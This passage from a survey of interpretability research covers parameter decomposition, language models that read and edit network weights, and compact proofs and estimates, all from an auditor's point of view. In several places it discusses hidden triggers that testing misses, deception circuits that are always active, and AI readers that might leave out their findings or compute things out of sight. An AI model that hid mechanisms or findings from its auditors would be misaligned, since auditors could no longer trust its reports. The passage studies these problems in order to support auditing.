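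Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is necessary. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. They also expect that better search methods could make the pieces substantially more robust. The practical standard seems reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model and can test the result. It is less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to state that a mechanism played no part in an answer, because that statement depends on "unimportant" pieces really being unimportant.

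### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with similar numbers of active parts. But the two methods have different training goals. VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output.

The researchers therefore also trained transcoders to match the final predictions. Some received the original model's activations at every layer, and others received the activations produced by the transcoders before them, including any errors. The table gives the rise in loss for transcoders that each imitate one layer.

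| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its advantage over the transcoders when they are tested under the conditions they were trained for. VPD's performance, however, hardly depends on the conditions. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors, which they would not need to do if they imitated each MLP accurately.

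VPD also largely avoids feature splitting, in which a larger set of features divides a general feature into several narrow ones. When the researchers compared a transcoder of 4,000 features with one of 32,000, 57 per cent of the smaller one's features had more than one match in the larger. The figure was 2.7 per cent when they compared two VPD decompositions, one with eight times the capacity of the other. The number of live pieces hardly changed as capacity grew.

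The results were less reassuring when the researchers changed the random start. They matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was about 0.5 for separate reading and writing vectors, but only 0.28 for whole pieces. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an auditor should be cautious about calling any one piece *the* mechanism.

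Goodfire's *Paper Summary* (2026) argues more confidently that the pieces must reflect real structure if they add up to the network, are simple, are rarely needed and still behave like the original. The adversarial tests show that they behave only approximately like the original, and the conditions evidently allow more than one set of pieces.

### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders replace only the MLPs, but VPD splits attention matrices in the same way as any others. Once it has split the query and key matrices, each head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

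```
score = sum over pairs of
        (v_query · x_now) * (u_query · R u_key) * (v_key · x_earlier)
```

The matrix R depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The first and last factors measure how strongly each token activates its piece. The middle factor comes from the weights, so researchers can calculate it without running the model.

In the second of the model's four attention layers, every query and key piece has weights in more than one head. One query-key pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Its query piece is important at 96.7 per cent of tokens and its key piece at 99.8 per cent. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, but removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. A researcher looking for a single "previous-token head" would have found only part of this mechanism.

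A second pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query piece responds to linking verbs like "is", and the key piece responds to "it". Together they make the verb attend back to "it", but sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An auditor would want to find this kind of flaw, which is visible only because the method, unlike the graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, explains why a head attends where it does.

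### Two circuits and a warning about small ones

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her". They ran the search twice, once with random and adversarial masks and once with everything outside the set switched off.

| Test | 150 pieces, found with adversarial masks | 6 pieces, found without them |
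|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the set off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks outside the set | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks outside the set | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that "princess" is female through the last attention layer to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the four from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", so that path matters. The six pieces also work for "The lady lost her crown".

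They are still a poor account of the computation. They predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, apparently because the set leaves out pathways that favour other words. Drori's pruned circuits similarly gave the right answer without computing it the way the model does. The 150-piece set is better but also incomplete, since adversarial masks reduce the probability of "her" to 0.443.

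The second example is "< u , v", where the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The two searches found 158 and 14 pieces. In the larger set, the second attention layer carries information about the open bracket to "v". This information then helps trigger a query in the third attention layer that searches earlier tokens for an opening bracket.

This example also shows how an ordinary ablation can mislead. Removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece set, with everything else switched off, leaves the probability at about 1. It falls to 0.021 only when the researchers apply adversarial masks to the other pieces. In a post announcing the paper, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they conclude that most other methods for finding subnetworks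 may give unfaithful results. Their evidence for this broad claim comes from a few prompts in one small model, but it is a good reason to run adversarial tests on other circuits.

Neither circuit is a program, because the graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt but not the rule by which it did so. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody can compute the output from a graph without the original model. In the XOR network, two pieces cover all the weights. One sends x + y to both hidden neurons, and the other computes h1 − 2×h2. Both are exact, but they leave out the biases and ReLUs between them, which make the network compute XOR. A language model has thousands of such nonlinear steps, and the researchers have only begun to study how pieces interact there.

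### Editing the model by hand

An engineer can change a piece of the weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on the same character elsewhere. They kept its reading vector and replaced its writing vector with one that raises the score for "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

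They compared this edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples changed other predictions near the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions more across the rest of the data. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

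Fine-tuning is still a better way to change a model when there are enough examples. The edit is more useful as evidence, because the researchers predicted from a piece's description what a specific change to the weights would do, and the original model behaved roughly as predicted. Christensen and Smith's edit to the golf fact is similar evidence.

### Larger models and criticism

In their post, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the size of the importance function is one obstacle. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters would need an importance function with 64 billion. Several training settings also need careful tuning for each model.

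*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied a different method, ASPD, to larger models. ASPD learns sparse features of the activations while splitting a weight matrix into pieces, and it switches on each piece exactly when the matching feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so training doesn't work backwards from the model's final predictions through every later layer.

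A comparison of ASPD and VPD used one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In one test, a language model was given four passages on which the same piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to identify the odd one out. On the Gemma matrix, it was right 62 per cent of the time for ASPD and 20 per cent for VPD, which is no better than chance. VPD's pieces also overlapped much more than ASPD's in the tokens on which they were active.

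This result is a serious warning about scaling VPD, but VPD's developers, who know how to tune it, did not run the comparison. On a similar test in the developers' own small model, VPD's pieces did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, once the developers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

ASPD makes the problem easier by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Cao and colleagues leave out VPD's ablation penalties, having found that their effects were mixed or negative, and ASPD's training doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights. Its pieces may be easier to name, but they come without the two properties that tie VPD's pieces most closely to the model. Cao and colleagues test the pieces in other ways, including by editing the weights. They also recovered known steps of GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John, such as detecting that a name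 has already appeared.

Another objection, from a commenter on the VPD post, is that the method looks for pieces that few tokens need, but the most worrying mechanisms, such as a tendency to deceive, might be active almost all the time. On the LessWrong copy of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers replies that VPD can find such pieces, as it did with the pair that attends to recent tokens. The researcher says it would have trouble only if many circuits in the same layer were all active at every token, or if two circuits were always active together. This answers part of the objection, but a model trained to pursue one goal in every conversation might well have several circuits that are always active together.

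### What an auditor must still trust

An auditor can independently check that the pieces and the remainder of a VPD decomposition add up exactly to the model's weights. The total therefore includes every mechanism, though a mechanism may be split among many pieces or sit in one that nobody has examined.

The importance function, which selects the pieces for a given input, is itself a large neural network that nobody has interpreted. It takes the original model's activations as input, so someone has to run the original model on a new passage before they can get the passage's short description. It also uses the whole passage, including later tokens, whereas the language model at each position uses only the tokens up to that point. Its choice of pieces could therefore, in principle, reflect information that the model didn't have. Training doesn't directly reward this, and the adversarial masks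 limit how much information the choice can convey, but an auditor would want to test for it.

For any one input, the auditor can check the selection by removing the rejected pieces in various combinations and comparing the outputs. This check does not rely on the importance function, but it covers only the inputs and combinations the auditor tries. A hidden trigger is a hard case because, if ordinary text never contains it, the importance function will not have been trained to identify the pieces that the trigger needs. A piece that is fully necessary at one token in ten million would also fall below the threshold for counting as live, so it might not appear in the list of 9,972.

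The auditor also depends on the names of the pieces. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, wrote each name from up to 30 examples of the piece in use and statistics about the surrounding tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that several names missed part of what the piece does. For instance, one piece in the circuit for "her" seems to matter when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, but its name doesn't include this.

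## Using language models to read and write weights

A language model named the pieces of the decomposed transformer using examples of text on which each piece was active. In late 2026, researchers began giving language models the weights themselves. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could identify what a small network had learned to do, repair networks that failed and write new ones without any training. They call this weight-space programming.

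Reading a network can mean naming its task, explaining its algorithm or writing a program that reproduces its behavior. For the textbook's XOR network, the name is "XOR", the explanation is the count of ones minus twice AND, and the program is the three-branch rule. A reader can guess a name from a few clues, and an explanation can sound plausible but be wrong. A program makes definite predictions that anyone can compare with the network's outputs.

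### What Astra did

The experiments varied greatly in size and in how much help Astra had. The table draws on summaries in Maier (2026), *Weight-Space Programming*, and Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. A "run" is one batch of the network's own outputs, which may cover hundreds of practice problems.

| Task | Weights | Tools | Result, with any baseline |
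|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | None | Right for 4 of 4 networks |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | None | Right for 3 of 3 networks |
| Name a small transformer's language, out of three | 7.2 million | Python | Right in 6 of 6 attempts on 3 models |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | None | 1,024 successes in 1,024 episodes, up from 0 in 256 |
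| Write networks for Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest | 20,000 | None | Scores of 517, 53 and 53, against 25, 55 and 89 for trained networks |
| Write a network for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | Python, 50 runs | Won 81 to 84% of 2,000 games against each of two small trained networks |
| Tell which of two models is sycophantic (too eager to agree) | 270 million | Python | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python, patterns on up to 16 texts | Right for 3 of 3 pairs |
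| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python, 50 runs | 48.1% on the MATH-500 test, up from 7.9% |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at mathematics | 270 million | Python, 50 runs | 7.7% at best, up from 6.8% |

Honnibal objects that the original post's summary does not distinguish between reading raw weights without tools and writing code to analyse them. Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of up to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python to analyse the weights, as human engineers routinely do. The objection is fair, because success at one technique is weak evidence of success at the other.

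Maier sorts the results by the amount of evidence. Thousands of episodes and test problems support the repairs and the game scores, while the naming experiments rest on three or four correct answers each. Someone guessing between two models would get all three answers right one time in eight. Even the large counts mostly come from testing a single product many times. Astra wrote one network for each game, so 1,000 episodes of Breakout show how well that network plays, but not how often Astra could write another as good.

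### How hard was it to name the games?

The four games were simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had five input channels, which the prompt labelled agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. The first layer had 32 neurons and therefore 16,000 weights, or 93 per cent of the network, each attached to a known cell and role. In the Breakout network, the weights for the agent lie along the bottom row, which suggests that the agent is a paddle.

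In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned the first layer into heat maps with three lines of Python, which combine the 32 weights for each cell and channel into one number measuring their overall size. Goedecke thinks a person could recognise at least three of the games from these maps. When a commenter on Hacker News disagreed, Goedecke replied that the maps look obvious to people who know what toy versions of games usually look like. Another commenter thought the post undervalued the result. Goedecke replied that the result was very impressive but not surprising, given what such models can already do in mathematics.

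Smaller models can do the task too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a model running on a laptop. It named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. This supports Goedecke's view that the labelled grid makes the games fairly easy to identify, though doing the arithmetic without a calculator is remarkable.

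Astra also drew the Pac-Man maze from the weights. To test whether it was treating the numbers as a picture, Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave it the raw colour values of a playing card image as a list, without the width or height. It guessed the jack of spades. They then changed the width from 100 pixels to 94, in case the answer depended on a round number, and Astra guessed the same card.

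The image generators could also be understood by inspecting their weights, because the last layer connects hidden neurons to pixels and its weights already look much like the shape being drawn. Astra named the shapes correctly but got part of the description wrong. Maier points out that it drew outlines, whereas the generators produce filled shapes.

The small transformers were a better test, because Takehi and colleagues removed the layers that connect them to text. Astra was only 48 to 62 per cent confident in its correct answers about the models' languages. But it also had to identify which attention heads copy tokens, and its list exactly matched measurements of the heads' behaviour in all three models. It found these heads using a published method that human researchers had developed.

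### Arithmetic and familiar patterns

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five data sets and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text, with no tools. The prompt omitted most of the helpful labels, including the class names, and identified the input channels only as red, green and blue.

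Claude was good at local calculations. It worked out that one network had been trained for only about three updates, partly from stored averages near 0.729. An average that starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value at each update reaches 0.729 after three updates. For a classifier of cats and dogs, Claude estimated the correlation between the red and green values in the training images at 0.93 to 0.95. The true figure was 0.932.

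Claude was much worse at identifying what the networks were for. CIFAR-10 is a very common set of small photographs with ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude recognised that one network was trained on it, and was 90 per cent confident. But it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

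The most revealing test moved the four vehicle classes to different output positions without changing how the network recognises them. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, but gave them the names of the classes that usually occupy those positions, so automobile and truck became deer and horse. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45 per cent confidence.

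Ahmed concludes that Claude combined real arithmetic at the input and output ends of the network with remembered facts about popular data sets. This fits Claude's own repeated reports that it had not followed the middle layers through to the output. Most of the tests are single runs on one model, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so the tests don't refute the results for Astra, which had smaller networks and better labels. But they do mean that correctly naming a network's task is weak evidence of understanding when the task is famous.

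### How the Qwen edit works

Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of space, a fault that its developers document. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs Astra's repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it.
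2. It ran the model on them, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.
3. In two layers, it looked at the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the stream. Each column w of this matrix is the vector that one hidden neuron adds when active, and the dot product u · w measures how far it pushes the model towards looping.
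4. It changed selected columns by the rule

```
new w = w - α * (u · w) * u
```

With α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, a column that wrote 1 unit along u writes −5 and so pushes the model away from looping. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each of the two layers. A column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

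Astra reached these choices by trial and error. On batches of practice problems, the original model scored about 9 per cent. Removing the loop direction from every column in both layers raised this to 33 per cent, and the final edit to 55 per cent. Editing along a random direction gave only 12.5 per cent, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on the loop direction and not just on changing the weights.

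On MATH-500, the share of answers that reached the token limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent. Scores also rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. Their experiment on Gemma 3, which rarely loops, supports this.

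Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the edit took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage. It is unclear how reliably Astra could repeat it, since there was only one attempt for each budget. The attempt with 25 runs reached only 14.1 per cent on MATH-500 and did worse on IFEval than the attempt with 10.

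### Doing the same job with a linear program

The edit adds a multiple of u to each column it changes, so the whole edit to a layer is a rank-one matrix u vᵀ, the same form as the pieces in parameter decomposition. At a token where the MLP's hidden activations are h, the edit adds (v · h) times u to the stream. Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, and choosing v, which determines which columns change and by how much, took about eight hours.

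Barry noticed that the second job is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with exact methods of solution:

```
minimise   the sum of |v_j|
such that  v · h <= -δ    at looping tokens
           |v · h| <= ε   at productive tokens
```

The first condition requires v to push the model away from looping by at least δ, and the other requires it to have almost no effect on normal reasoning. In practice no v satisfies every condition, so violations are penalised. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to zero, so this also determines which columns to edit. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the problem again. Each solution took about a minute.

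| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | about 130,000 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | about 16,000 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | about 16,000 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

For the last row, a simple repetition detector sorted the model's own outputs into looping and productive text, so no language model was used to find the direction. Barry also found that a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations while the model runs, has the same effect. Goedecke had already described the repair as what a competent researcher would try. Maier notes that the original post does not compare it with simpler remedies, such as different settings for choosing the next token.

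The linear program benefited from hindsight, because Barry took the two layers and the form of the edit from Astra. Astra contributed a diagnosis and a workable plan, carried out with known techniques. The repair is strong evidence for the diagnosis, but the diagnosis explains only one fault. It doesn't explain what makes the model begin to loop, or how the model does mathematics when it isn't looping.

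The driving network comes closer to a test of reading trained weights. The car had to back up before jumping over a ramp, but it never did. Given the weights and a recording of one failure, Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded every time. The repair is impressive, but it is one edit to one network, and it could have worked by overriding the learned behaviour, which takes less understanding than explaining it.

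### Writing the weights by hand

Writing a network is a different skill from reading one because it starts with the algorithm. For Breakout, Astra designed a rule that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then expressed the rule in weights, much as Tracr compiles a program. Its network far outscored one that had trained for 500 million steps, but the trained networks were ahead in Seaquest and slightly ahead in Asterix. In Go, Astra's network won 70 to 79 per cent of games against a trained network of the same size, or 26 to 43 per cent when Astra could not run its network while writing it. Maier would have liked to see the same rules written as ordinary code for comparison, since the code might play just as well and the network would then add nothing.

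In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Claude could not fit the weights to data, but it saw the network's errors after each of 50 attempts. Three runs ended with accuracies of 88 to 91 per cent. The networks used hand-drawn templates of digits, and most had detectors for loops and corners, which were standard techniques before training replaced them. Toumbourou found similar hand-crafted features in Astra's Go network.

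The largest study is *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks, with instructions to keep the weights understandable. In all 26 of its runs on the algorithmic tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a network that got all 2,000 new examples right. It usually did so early and used its remaining attempts to make the network smaller. The median size of the smallest perfect network was 166 parameters for Opus 5.5, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5.

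One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B. It repeatedly replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, which leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged. Starting from 12 and 8, the steps give (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the answer is 4. Three ReLU units carry out each step, and the network repeats the step 1,000 times.

Anyone who knows this can work out where the network is reliable. Each step lowers the larger number by at least 1 until the two are equal, and the calculation then takes two more steps. Numbers up to 999 therefore never need more than 1,000 steps. Given 5,000 and 1, the same block would still hold 4,000 and 1 when it stopped. The tests used only three-digit numbers, so they could not have revealed this failure.

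Language tasks have no such algorithm. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive has 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a word like "not". It does much better than always giving the most common answer, but the networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than that baseline. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim uses an AI-written program to fill 97 per cent of a language model's stored weights with statistics about its training text. Ordinary training still sets the remaining 103 million parameters, and nobody has explained them.

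These networks are readable because an AI system wrote them to a known design, not because their algorithms were recovered from trained weights. For trained networks, the experiments demonstrated naming in a handful of small cases and explained a few parts, such as the copying heads, but did not produce a program that reproduces a trained network. AI agents later translated a game-playing network into Python, but Astra had written that network. Ahmed describes a more specialised system, Weight Oracles, which trains language models to read weights and uses ordinary code for the steps of the calculation that don't involve weights. It predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy, though predicting outputs is not the same as writing down the method that produces them.

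### Checking a reader that nobody trusts

An AI reader can be wrong, as Claude was about the satellite images, and it could in principle leave out something it found. Reading its written reasoning offers limited protection. Eam and Skye worry that a model that can decode a picture from a list of numbers without tools can do a good deal of computation that never appears in its text. An auditor therefore needs checks that don't depend on the AI reader's honesty or skill.

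Takehi and colleagues made this easier by releasing all their prompts, replies and code. An engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rebuilt the edited Qwen model from the logs and repeated its evaluation, which confirmed the effect of the edit. Confirming an explanation requires testing a prediction, and Ahmed proposes giving the reader one specific input and asking for the network's exact outputs. The reader should get close only if it has followed the computation rather than recognised a familiar data set. Reordering the outputs or scrambling the weights, as Ahmed did, is an easy way to catch a reader that relies on memory.

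To test descriptions of networks, Mehta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 describe each network in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from only the description and the task. On the algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was right on all the new examples, but this alone is weak evidence that the descriptions helped, because Opus 5.5 had solved the same tasks without them. The networks' size is more informative, since rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without a description had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 without a description.

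The descriptions evidently carry information about the method. But the same model wrote and interpreted them, so the two sessions may share assumptions that the text leaves out. And comparing outputs detects an omission only if it changes the output on some test input.

A puzzle network discussed on the *jane street puzzle blog* is an extreme case. Its weights are whole numbers, a strong sign that someone wrote them by hand. The network computes MD5, a standard function that turns any text into 128 bits, and compares the result with 128 bits stored in its biases. The phrase "bitter lesson" matches, which anyone can confirm with ordinary MD5 software. If a reader had reported that the network rejects every input, a billion random tests would almost certainly not have exposed the mistake, because a random input has about one chance in 2^128 of matching. Testing outputs therefore cannot confirm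 a report that a network has no hidden trigger, although a single input can prove that it has one.

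## Proofs, estimates and theoretical limits

A proof can rule out a hidden trigger that random tests would almost certainly miss. Proofs also offer a way to measure understanding, because someone who knows how a network works should be able to establish facts about it with less computation than running it on every input would take.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention layer with one head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and no MLP. They trained 151 such models from different random starts. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

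Each proof guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some number *b*. It consists of a program that calculates *b* from the weights and a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless guarantee about the model's accuracy, while one that runs the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the model, but it is the longest proof because each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. For sequences of ten numbers, it would have to check more than 10^18 inputs.

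To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how one of the models does the task. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, wherever the two appear in the sequence, and copies what it attends to. In the sequence 41, 40, 12, 7, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. With average figures for the 151 models, 41 then scores about 12 points higher than 40. For the sequence 41, 40, 40, 40, the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, which other parts of the model might overturn.

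Because order hardly matters, a shorter proof needs to check only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The model's answer on a mixed sequence can be deduced from its answers on pure sequences made of the same numbers. There are at most 64^3 (about 262,000) ways to choose the three numbers, and the computation required grows only with the square of the sequence's length. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations.

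| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Pure sequences ("cubic") | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Faster than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee would hold even if the researchers had misunderstood the model, because a wrong account of the mechanism would lower *b* without making it false. However, a guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, and an auditor wouldn't know which sequences produced them.

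Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variations on faster ones. To measure how much each strategy leaves unexplained, they counted the dimensions it must treat as arbitrary. Brute force leaves 2^30, or about a billion, because it treats the model as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000. Strategies that explained more were generally shorter, and a more faithful account of the mechanism generally gave a better guarantee for a given length. They also checked the approach on 604 models trained on other sequence lengths.

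### Structureless errors

The fastest proofs guarantee much lower accuracy than the models achieve, although the account of the mechanism seems to be right. In the calculation that sets attention, one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like noise and does little harm in practice, but a proof can't assume that it is harmless. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablating the unexplained parts by giving them the values that damage accuracy most.

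They call these leftovers structureless errors, and the errors compound as they pass through successive parts of a model. Suppose two lists each contain 32 numbers, all randomly 1 or −1. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products typically gives a total of about 6 in absolute value, but someone who knows only the sizes of the entries must allow for a total as large as 32. The table shows the results when matrices of random 1s and −1s are placed between the two lists.

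| Random 32 × 32 matrices in between | Typical size of the result | Worst case to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 181 | 32,768 |

The ratio between the worst case and the typical case rises from about 6 to 181. Similarly, in the experiment, one strategy simplified the direct path from the last number to the output and guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3 per cent, but the guarantee fell to about 0.0003 per cent when the researchers bounded the leftover errors by their overall size alone.

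These models have only one layer. For a language model with dozens of layers, a compact proof of this kind would probably guarantee nothing useful unless researchers found structure in the parts of the model left unexplained or trained the model to have fewer such parts.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC's researchers calculate estimates instead of looking for proofs, so their results can be wrong. They can treat errors as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be correlated, which lets them use the typical case, while a proof has to cover the worst case.

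*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. A mechanistic estimate is derived from the model's structure, not from the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried, although a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would change the estimate only for those 100 inputs, out of perhaps 2^100, until there was a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

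The textbook's XOR network allows a simple mechanistic estimate. Suppose x and y are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the average output:

1. The sum s = x + y has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6.
2. Treat s as if it followed a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Standard formulas then give an average of about 1.001 for h1 = relu(s) and 0.163 for h2 = relu(s − 1).
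3. The estimated average output is 1.001 − 2 × 0.163, or about 0.675.

The exact average is 2/3, or about 0.667, because the true averages of h1 and h2 are 1 and 1/6. The estimate, which doesn't require running the network on any input, is off by about 0.009. Random sampling would need about 760 runs to get a typical error that small.

The error arises because s doesn't follow a normal distribution. Statistics called cumulants can correct for this. The first-order cumulants are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates those of each layer in turn, keeping more of them for greater accuracy.

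### Competing with random sampling

Sampling is a demanding baseline, because it works on any network and its error shrinks predictably as the number of runs grows. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well. It concerns networks that take a context c and a random input x. For every architecture, there should be an estimator such that, for every setting of the weights, some explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights lets the estimator satisfy two conditions for every tolerance ε:

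```
running time       <= constant * (1/ε²) * (time for one run of the network)
mean squared error <= ε² * (variance of the output over x)
```

Both sides of the second line are averages over random contexts, because otherwise an "explanation" could simply contain the answer. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. A second version is that an algorithm can also find one alongside training, using about as much compute as training itself.

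The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This would greatly change the term's meaning, because ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it. It wouldn't be a readable program, but it could still help an auditor who needs a numerical estimate.

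Estimates should help most with rare events. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to produce the catastrophe once. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10^-18. Multiplying is valid only if the three events are in fact independent.

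The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove two theorems about MLPs whose layers all have width n. They assume a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, inputs from a standard normal distribution, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The results hold on average over the random weights, as n grows:

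- An estimator achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², an estimator needs time of order only n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

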